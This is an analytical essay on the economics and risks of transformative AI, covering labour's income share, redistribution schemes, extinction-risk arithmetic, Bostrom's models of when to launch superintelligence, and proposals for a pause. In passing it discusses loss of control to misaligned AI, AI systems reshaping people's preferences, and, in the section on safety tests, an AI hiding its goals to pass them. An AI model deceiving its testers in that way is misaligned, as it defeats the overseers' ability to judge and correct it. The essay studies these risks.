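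*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares giving everyone a stake in capital with taxing its owners and dividing the proceeds. The two can produce the same incomes in theory, but owners may move capital abroad or understate its value, so the tax would leave more inequality. A tax on each use of AI, like the one in *Position*, would help at first. Over time it would raise less relative to the economy, because the owners of scarce hardware would take most of the income that AI generated.

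Taxing some workers to compensate others could also work for a time. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes an economy in which AI lowers the pay of workers it can replace and raises the pay of workers it assists. Total output grows, so the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead. But as the gap widens, the winners must give up a growing share of their wages. If AI replaced them too, the money would have to come from capital.

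### Workers' share of income in 2026

Workers in the United States now receive an unusually small share of what the economy produces. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), pay and benefits came to 53.0 per cent of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of national income, a measure that covers the whole economy.

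Most of this decline came before today's AI, so it may not be the beginning of Restrepo's long run. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the business figure at 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but we can't use these totals to separate its effect from those of trade, weaker unions or profits rising for other reasons.

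The latest changes are also small enough for revisions to matter. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reported the bureau's first estimate for the second quarter as 52.8 per cent. That is lower than the supposed record low for the third quarter, so the bureau must have since raised its second-quarter estimate. It will revise the third-quarter figures on 8 December.

Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay rose 1.0 per cent after inflation and total hours worked rose 0.2 per cent, which does not look like mass replacement of workers either. Output per hour rose 2.1 per cent, so workers were getting a smaller share of a larger total. Kulveit and colleagues would call that relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet their basic needs. Even the relative loss is uncertain, because a dividend counts as capital income whether it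 goes to a billionaire or to a retired teacher's pension fund. None of these statistics measures how much influence people have over companies or governments.

### Could people keep their influence anyway?

Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power if AI systems did what people wanted. Humans own the capital, so they would receive the income from it, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. Consumers with money would also keep their influence over culture, because companies would make what they wanted to buy.

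His main argument is that the people who run the few countries and companies leading in AI could avoid losing control. Truthful AI advisers would warn them of the danger, and these leaders would be few enough to negotiate a way out. So he expects power to concentrate in a few hands. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, is about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that developers had successfully aligned. This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose out, but people outside the small group still could.

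Ordinary citizens could have AI advisers too. Few people have time to read a national budget, but an AI could read it for them, explain who would lose money and help them organise. Kulveit recommends developing such representatives, but in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* he doubts that they would be enough, and complains that economic remedies ignore where people's preferences come from. An adviser that faithfully pursues its owner's wishes offers little protection if other AI systems have already changed those wishes. Governments might also keep the most capable systems for themselves.

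*How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that people would still have the vote. It adds that taxing AI systems might do less economic damage than taxing people, because AI systems may have no wish to work less. People could therefore receive generous payments without working, provided their votes still counted.

There is some evidence that people would not lose power and income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) note that social spending in rich countries has risen from less than 10 per cent of national income in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 per cent today. They argue that if the rich had as much political power as many people think, they would have prevented this rise. The three run Mechanize, a company that hopes to automate all work, so they have an interest in a reassuring answer. The trend is real, but it took place while employers and governments still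 needed workers.

Pensioners are a closer comparison. Trammell and Ho (2026) observe in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that nearly every developed country supports elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. A pensioner can't force the state to pay her. She gets her money because taxpayers support a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats, and each expects the others to keep supporting it. This arrangement could last indefinitely without human labour.

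But workers support pensioners partly because they expect to become pensioners themselves, and AI systems wouldn't have that reason. Trammell and Ho also suggest that democracy may have spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because factories brought together literate workers who could strike. If so, pensioners have been relying indirectly on workers' bargaining power.

Competition between countries needn't force governments to abandon their citizens. If automation made a country ten times as productive, paying every citizen today's average income would take a tenth of its output, less than rich countries already spend on social programmes. A rival that spent nothing on its people could invest a little more, which might matter in a close arms race. But both governments would gain by agreeing not to compete by cutting support for their citizens.

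Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people:

- A basic income gives people money, and they influence its source only through their votes.
- A sovereign wealth fund also makes the state a shareholder, so it can vote on what companies do and collect dividends even if they move abroad.
- Universal basic capital gives each citizen shares of their own.
- The most extreme version adds a switch with which each owner can shut down some of the machines, much as workers can withhold their labour.

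They admit that the switches sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous, but the other schemes give people no way to enforce their claims themselves. A shareholder's vote matters only if the company and the courts respect it. Ownership can also become a formality. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kings lost that power partly through rebellion and civil war, so their example is weak evidence that owners would lose theirs without conflict, but it does show that people can keep a title after losing the power that came with it.

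People might still notice the trend in time. Davidson thinks a slow loss of power would be easier to study and resist than a sudden takeover, and that AI could help. *Why do we need social singularity?* likewise questions accounts in which AI keeps improving without interruption while people's influence declines. Voters who were losing their incomes would have a strong motive to interrupt AI's progress, but they would need to act while strikes, votes and public opinion still had some force.

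### Is secure dependence a kind of coexistence?

Suppose the payments do continue. Barnett and colleagues imagine thousands of robots for each human, and calculate that a tenfold increase in output could let Americans retire at 18 on more than $150,000 a year. They compare this future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94 per cent of the workforce and citizens receive a minimum pension of over $5,700 a month. But the comparison leaves out who holds power, since AI might run the government and the army, which migrants in Qatar don't do.

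If people could never take back control, such a life would be secure dependence, which is coexistence only in the broad sense. Davidson comes closest to welcoming it, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent and that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues would still call it a catastrophe, and Sienicki and Sienicki wouldn't call it coexistence.

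This disagreement is partly about whether running one's own affairs matters apart from the comfort it brings. Restrepo raises a related worry about work, which has given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. He says the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but in an AGI world nobody would notice much difference.

Dependent people would have some protection against worse treatment if they could still vote out a government, replace an AI system or live for a while without it. Without those options, they would have to trust whoever or whatever supported them to keep doing so indefinitely, and their children would inherit the arrangement without having agreed to it.

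## What are the risks of never building advanced AI, or of waiting?

People who never built superintelligence could not lose a war to it or become dependent on it. But they would still grow old, and they would still have nuclear weapons and ever better tools for engineering diseases. Supporters of a twenty-year wait and supporters of a permanent ban both want AI developers to stop now, but the first group accepts those dangers for twenty years and the second for as long as civilisation lasts.

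### Deaths from ageing and disease

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is slightly low for 2026. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, gives about 174,000 a day, or 63.6 million over the year. The yearly total is projected to reach 122.9 million by 2100, largely because there will be far more old people.

At today's rate, about 640 million people, or one in thirteen, would die during a ten-year delay. The delay wouldn't cause all of those deaths. Even if a superintelligence found cures at once, doctors would need time to test them and treat billions of people. Medicine would also keep improving without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could come from specialised AI, or from research that doesn't use AI.

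The lives lost by not building superintelligence are therefore those that medicine would save with it but not without it. Suppose a superintelligence could end ageing in ten years and ordinary research would take two hundred. More than ten billion people would die in between. If ordinary research needed only thirty years, far fewer would die. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and the comparison assumes that the superintelligence doesn't kill everyone first.

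### Could humanity die out without AI?

Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes are a very small part of the danger. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out a limit from how long humans have already survived. If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If their yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, they would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the actual risk is almost certainly lower. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, their chance would have been one in ten. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000.

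Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record might just mean that our ancestors were lucky. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the risk had been high, any surviving species would probably have developed science early, and so would see only a short history behind it. Correcting for this bias less than doubled the limits in their simplest model. The correction would be much larger if a species needed a nearly fixed length of time to develop science, but they find that implausible.

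In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the estimate ignores weaknesses of modern civilisation that early humans didn't share. Even if those weaknesses made the risk ten times higher than 1 in 870,000 a year, it would be only about 0.1 per cent a century.

Dangers that people create are much harder to estimate, because there is no long record to learn from. The best-known attempt is in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. His main estimates for the following hundred years were:

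| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |

Without the last row, these estimates add up to about 9 per cent over the century, or 0.09 per cent a year. They are one philosopher's judgements and cover permanent collapse and tyranny as well as extinction.

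Engineered disease accounts for over a third of that 9 per cent, and experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins contrast Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 with the view of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who call the chance of full extinction from an engineered disease "extremely low". A newer worry is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in all existing life. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to efforts to create them, because immune systems and natural predators would probably fail to stop them.

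Nuclear war could kill billions, mainly through famine. One team estimates that over five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, as smoke blocked sunlight and crops failed. Another team expects much less smoke and a milder effect. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would leave survivors much less able to cope with later disasters.

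### Fewer people and fewer ideas

A world without superintelligence might also end up with too few people. Demographers expect deaths to overtake births, after which the world population will shrink (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, *How many people die and how many are born each year?*). In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue that nothing guarantees the population will then level off. If each generation were a fifth smaller than the one before, the population would fall by almost nine tenths in ten generations.

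The economist Charles Jones worked out what this could do to invention in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In a simple version of his model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. Suppose knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year at first and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The growth rate of knowledge then shrinks by 1 per cent a year too, and all the future growth adds up to

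0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2

Knowledge therefore levels off at e² (about 7.4) times its present level, whereas with a stable population it would have kept growing forever.

This is a reason to worry about never building advanced AI, but hardly a reason to hurry, since the decline would take centuries. It is also a weaker reason than it was in 2022, because AI systems well short of superintelligence already do a growing share of research. A ban that left these systems in use would preserve much of their contribution.

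### How small risks add up

If the chance of extinction is r every year, the chance that it happens at some point in n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | Nearly 100% |

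A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, close to what Ord's figures imply without AI, gives a 63 per cent chance of extinction over a thousand years. This is the strongest argument against never building advanced AI, because a permanent ban would have to last through all those years.

This argument is much weaker against waiting than against never building advanced AI. At the same yearly risk, waiting ten years adds only 1 percentage point of risk, and waiting fifty adds about 5. If waiting lowered the risk from superintelligence from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, it would make extinction less likely overall, though many people alive today would die in the meantime.

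The table also uses the same risk for every year. If the risk instead kept falling fast enough, as in the earlier example of keeping control over machines, humanity could have a good chance of surviving indefinitely. So the case against never building superintelligence depends on whether the risk would fall that fast without it.

### Is this a "time of perils"?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought the risk of humanity destroying itself might fall. He imagined civilisations on many worlds discovering science and quickly gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some would learn to limit that power and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others would perish. On this view, humanity is in unusual danger now but will be fairly safe if it survives the next few centuries.

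Humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent each century, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving two centuries, but only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give an economic reason to expect the danger to pass and argue that faster technological progress would usually help people survive it. Aschenbrenner runs a fund that invests in AI, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

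Their simplest model has no safety policy, so the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through three stages with yearly risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent before it becomes safe. If each stage lasts fifty years, the yearly risks add up to 25 per cent, and the chance of survival is about 78 per cent. If humanity moves through the stages twice as fast, the risks add up to 12.5 per cent, and the chance of survival rises to about 88 per cent. If progress stops permanently in the middle stage, extinction is certain eventually.

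By the same reasoning, going back to the technology of 1924 would not make people safe for long. Even if the yearly risk was lower then, they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

Perhaps no level of technology is safe. If so, catastrophe is certain however fast technology advances, so faster progress can't make it more likely. Faster progress could make it happen sooner, though, which would matter a lot to the people alive at the time.

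### Why richer people might buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that can trade consumption for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. They write the yearly risk as

k × A^α × x^β

Here k is a constant and A is the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume. People consume a share x of this and give up the rest for safety. Risk rises with technology at a rate set by α and falls as x falls, at a rate set by β. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

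When people are poor, they value extra consumption more than extra safety, so they consume everything they can and the risk rises with technology. Once they are rich, another holiday adds little to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they start to give up consumption for safety, and eventually the risk falls. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

In the paper's example, α is 1, β is 2, γ is 1.5 and technology improves by 2 per cent a year. In the long run x falls by 1.2 per cent a year, so the yearly risk changes by

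1 × 2% − 2 × 1.2% = −0.4%

People's consumption still grows by the remaining 0.8 per cent a year. If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent today, it rises for about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If γ is not above 1, the risk never falls fast enough, and humanity eventually dies out.

If technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, people would skip ten dangerous years, but their chance of survival would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. If hurrying also added a one-off risk of just over 1 per cent from a badly tested superintelligence, the gain would disappear.

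The danger from superintelligence seems to be mainly this kind of transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their conclusion is much less certain for transition risk. If each new invention carries the same risk no matter when people make it, speed makes no difference. If several inventions are more dangerous when they arrive together than one after another, going faster can increase the risk. And if all the risk came from new inventions, stopping altogether would be safest.

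Their argument is also about speeding up all technology together. They note that it may be better to speed up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases. A ban on superintelligence could leave most other research alone, so it need not cause the stagnation they warn about. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. This is a good argument against halting all progress, but it doesn't settle how fast to develop the most dangerous technologies.

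### Would the risk really fall?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who believe we live in a time of perils have mostly assumed that the risk will later fall. They say the danger is high today because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. But future technology will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning we would expect the danger to grow.

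Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, and tests it with the example of countries becoming more united. A country with a twentieth of the world's population already has reason to protect its own people. A world government would have twenty times as many people to protect. That might lead it to take extinction more seriously, but not nearly enough to make the risk negligible.

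Ord considers the economic argument one of the best, but has doubts about the version that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. In that model, risk came from consumption, whereas the dangers that worry people most come from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers. A system that could push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, so Ord thinks developing one would be a bad idea.

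Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model, in which technology itself raises the risk, answers Thorstad's criticism of the earlier one. But that model still assumes that governments spend sensibly on safety. Thorstad points out that everyone benefits from safety whoever pays for it, so each country would rather let others pay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that poor coordination could stop societies from turning their wealth into safety. A commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that countries that fear conquest will pay for dangerous weapons, however rich they are.

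Nuclear weapons offer some evidence for both sides. The world's stockpile has fallen from over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500, so countries do sometimes reduce a danger they have created. But they have kept enough warheads to cause a catastrophe, even though they are much richer than when they built them.

Thorstad is right that nobody has shown the risk will fall. This makes never building advanced AI look worse, because a constant risk would eventually be fatal. But he leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils, for example by helping countries avoid wars or by stopping new diseases early. That possibility is the main thing people would give up with a permanent ban. It needs evidence as much as other hopes for lower risk do, and a superintelligence could protect people from engineered diseases only if it didn't become a greater danger itself.

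### What waiting could buy

A delay would give researchers time to learn how to control AI systems and check what goals they have. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher think this research could take decades. (This is Peter Barnett of MIRI's technical governance team, not the Barnett who helps run Mechanize.) A delay would also give governments time to build ways of inspecting data centres, tracking advanced chips and responding to emergencies.

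Bostrom expects extra time to be most useful after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they release it widely. Researchers could then test the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and use it to help with their work. He often favours a pause of months or a few years at that point.

Barnett and Scher want to stop earlier, before AI reaches dangerous levels. Researchers would have more time, but they wouldn't have the system whose behaviour they most need to understand. An early halt could achieve a lot if progress depends mainly on theory and on studying weaker models, but researchers might learn little in twenty years if it depends on experiments with that system. An early halt would still be the better choice if the system were too dangerous even to test.

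### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do more harm than good. A country might sign an agreement and keep developing AI in secret, or work might move to countries and companies that care less about safety. If the law exempted national security, armies could end up with the most advanced AI, under less public scrutiny. A pause that came too early might seem pointless, and people would then be less willing to pause again when it mattered.

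Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubled every two years, developers could buy 32 times as much after a ten-year pause, and the first new models might be far stronger than any that people had learned to manage. Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent this by restricting computing infrastructure and banning research into better algorithms.

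Those restrictions would need more policing. A government that can inspect every large data centre and punish forbidden research could use the same powers against its opponents, and a worldwide authority would leave people nowhere to escape to. Weaker enforcement would reduce that danger but make cheating easier. Barnett and Scher accept that their proposal carries some risk of abuse by authoritarians, and hope that careful design and enforcement by many countries would limit it.

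A temporary halt might also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Even if each official reasoned consistently, those in charge might always be people who expected to live for decades and preferred to wait. When they grew old, younger officials with the same preference would replace them.

Finally, the world might be more dangerous during a pause than it is today. Even AI short of superintelligence could help criminals make weapons or bring countries closer to war. If that raised the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, a twenty-year pause would carry a total risk of about 6 per cent instead of 2.

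How likely these failures are depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause by a leading company, which would use its head start to do more safety work. This needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But the leading companies may be only months apart, which would leave little time. A national government could impose a longer pause, but with more risk of military exemptions and bad rules. An international ban could close those loopholes, but it would be the hardest to end. He also suggests a more limited pause, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

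Measures that only slow companies down could have mixed effects too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that choose between speed and safety. Giving each company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how much they already have. Limiting their computing power would therefore delay AGI in the model without necessarily making it safer.

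### MIRI's four scenarios

Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered supergeniuses could help humanity do it safely. Barnett and Scher would also lift their proposed halt once researchers had good reason to think they could continue without a catastrophe, so both pairs are arguing for delay rather than a permanent ban.

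They compare four ways in which governments might respond to AI:

- **Off switch and halt.** Countries build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, and use them when they decide to.
- **US national project.** The American government races to build superintelligence first and uses it to control AI development worldwide.
- **Light touch.** Private companies carry on with little interference, much as they do now.
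- **Threat of sabotage.** Rival countries hold each other back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

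These ratings are judgements based largely on the belief that superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone. Someone who put that risk at 5 per cent would fill in the first column differently. The comparison also leaves out deaths from ageing and the risk of catastrophes unrelated to AI, although Barnett and Scher list slower progress towards AI's benefits as a drawback of a halt.

The low ratings for a halt also seem to depend on countries obeying it. If one cheated, that could lead to a secret national project and a high risk of war. Mutual sabotage has a similar weakness, because security at AI laboratories would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what was happening and interfere.

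The proposal to build the off switch first is easier to defend than the halt. People who disagree about the danger could still agree that governments should be able to stop an AI project that is going badly wrong. Building that ability wouldn't commit governments to a long ban, though it would require some of the same policing.

### Support for a halt in late 2026

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, as Reason explains in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The bill has not become law. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

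An American law would do little by itself to stop developers in China. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model available for download is about three months behind the best public American ones.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits have also sued to halt frontier AI development, relying on California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). Chatbot subscribers, by contrast, are suing AI companies because the companies' leaders publicly supported slowing down (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). If the subscribers won, companies would find it harder to agree on a pause without the government's help.

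In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of American adults held that view and only 8 per cent thought development was too slow. A September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026), found that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Neither figure measures support for a ban or how long people would be willing to wait for advanced AI.

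## How much risk of extinction is worth accepting for people alive today?

Bostrom tries to work out how much danger from AI would be worth accepting for its benefits, which polls about how worried people are can't show. He considers only people who are already alive, and asks how launching a superintelligence would change their life expectancy.

### The break-even risk

Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He supposes that if a superintelligence ended ageing, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

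Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching then gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years. That is more than 40 years if

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If success added only 20 years, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The general condition is

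x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch. The terms q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If life afterwards were twice as good, the two break-even figures would rise to 98.6 and 67 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is only the risk at which average life expectancy is the same with or without a launch. At a risk of 96 per cent, launching would raise the average from 40 years to 56, but with a 24 in 25 chance that everyone would die that day. When a reader on the forum LessWrong took the figure as a risk people should accept, Bostrom replied that this would be highly misleading. The simple model does not account for how the extra years are shared out, and it treats a person's thousandth year as worth as much as their fiftieth.

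### How long is it worth waiting?

Developers could also launch later, after more safety work. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and shrinks at a steady rate r. If developers launch after t years, people can expect to live for an average of

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the years people live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. This total is highest if developers launch when the risk has fallen to

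(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the best moment comes when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent. The risk takes eight months to fall to that level if it starts at 20 per cent, and about nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

When the risk of extinction is 20 per cent, another year of safety work would lower it by two percentage points. But in the model each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and would then lose an 80 per cent chance of a very long life. That loss also amounts to two percentage points (2.5 per cent of 80 per cent), so there is little to gain by waiting much longer.

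Long waits make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety progress is fairly slow. Fast progress soon makes the risk small, and waiting achieves little if there is almost no progress.

The yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent is too high, though. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and are as likely to die next year as in any later year they live to see. In reality most deaths come late in life, and fewer than 0.8 per cent of people die each year. In the model, 22 per cent of people die during a ten-year delay, but at today's rate about 8 per cent would. With the real death rate, the best wait from a starting risk of 20 per cent is about eleven years instead of eight months, or slightly less because today's population will grow older. The later versions of the model also start from 2.5 per cent, so they are a better guide to what lengthens or shortens the wait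 than to how long it should be.

### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one after another:

- **Discounting.** People may care less about a year of life the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. This alone lowers the break-even risk in the simple case from 97 to 44 per cent.
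- **Quality of life.** Life after a successful launch is twice as good, which is a reason to launch sooner. Making it thousands of times better would change little more, because what matters by then is the chance of living to see it.
- **Risk aversion.** Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die at once. Bostrom therefore makes each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics.

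The table gives the best wait in four cases. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year | 80% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
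| With life twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years | Launch at once | 27.1 years |
| With risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| *Risk left at launch in the last version* | *18%* | *21%* | *48%* | *58%* |

The discount rate changes the answer most, and there is no agreement on what it should be. The last row is also hard to reconcile with ordinary caution, because even after Bostrom allows for risk aversion, the best policy in the second case is to launch with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

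### Why move quickly and then pause?

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a steady rate. He expects a burst of progress once researchers have the real system to work on, which fades as they solve the easier problems. In his main example, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five years after that, and 2 per cent from then on. A system that began with a 20 per cent risk would improve like this:

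| Time since developers built the system | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 3.6 months | 13.9% |
| 1.3 years | 10.5% |
| 6.3 years | 8.1% |

A pause removes almost half the risk in its first 1.3 years, but only 2.4 percentage points in the next five. The best pause is therefore 1.3 years for a system with an initial risk of 20 or 50 per cent. It is under four months if the initial risk is 5 per cent and more than six years if it is 80 per cent.

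Bostrom also considers what would happen if developers could reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the risk is now 20 per cent, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until AGI arrives. If developers could skip those ten years, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch.

This advice depends on the burst of progress, and Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate the idea. It also depends on the pause happening. Developers who hurried to build the system and then launched it immediately because a rival was close behind would take a 20 per cent risk instead of a 10.5 per cent one. Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could fail, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

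The best length of pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. If nearly finished AGI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, the best pause at a 20 per cent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to less than seven months. If medicine had already ended ageing, the best pause at an 80 per cent risk would grow from about six years to 18 years, or to nearly 34 with a discount rate of 1.5 per cent.

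### What safety tests add

So far the model assumes that developers know how dangerous their system is. In another version of Bostrom's model, they initially consider seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, equally likely. They test the system each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails the test 30 per cent of the time.

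Developers then need a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date. They launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In the main example, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another example, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk, because developers no longer hold back systems that are probably safe.

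These tests are crude, since a system with a 20 per cent risk passes nearly as often as one with a 10 per cent risk. Real tests might be less trustworthy than these, because an AI that was hiding its goals would try to pass them.

### The old, the young and the worst off

The best date to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects it to bring. If she cares only about how long she will live, she loses nothing by waiting until her risk of dying starts to rise, and she gains from every safety improvement made in the meantime. An 85-year-old may not live through even a short delay. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

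Many ethical theories give extra weight to helping people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would mostly benefit from one. Someone might answer that the old have already had their share of life, and that dying at 30 is a much greater misfortune than dying at 80. That would favour the young, and therefore a later launch.

Bostrom thinks this answer confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but it doesn't show that they would want to risk their grandchildren's lives to get more of it.

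### What if the extra centuries never come?

All this depends on superintelligence giving people very long lives. If success gave the average person 80 more years of life instead of 40, the break-even risk of extinction would be 50 per cent. With 200 more years, it would be 80 per cent.

The average also doesn't show who benefits. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that only billionaires might get the treatments. If one person in a hundred gained 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, average life expectancy would be about 54 years and the break-even risk would be 25 per cent, even though any risk would be a loss for the other 99.

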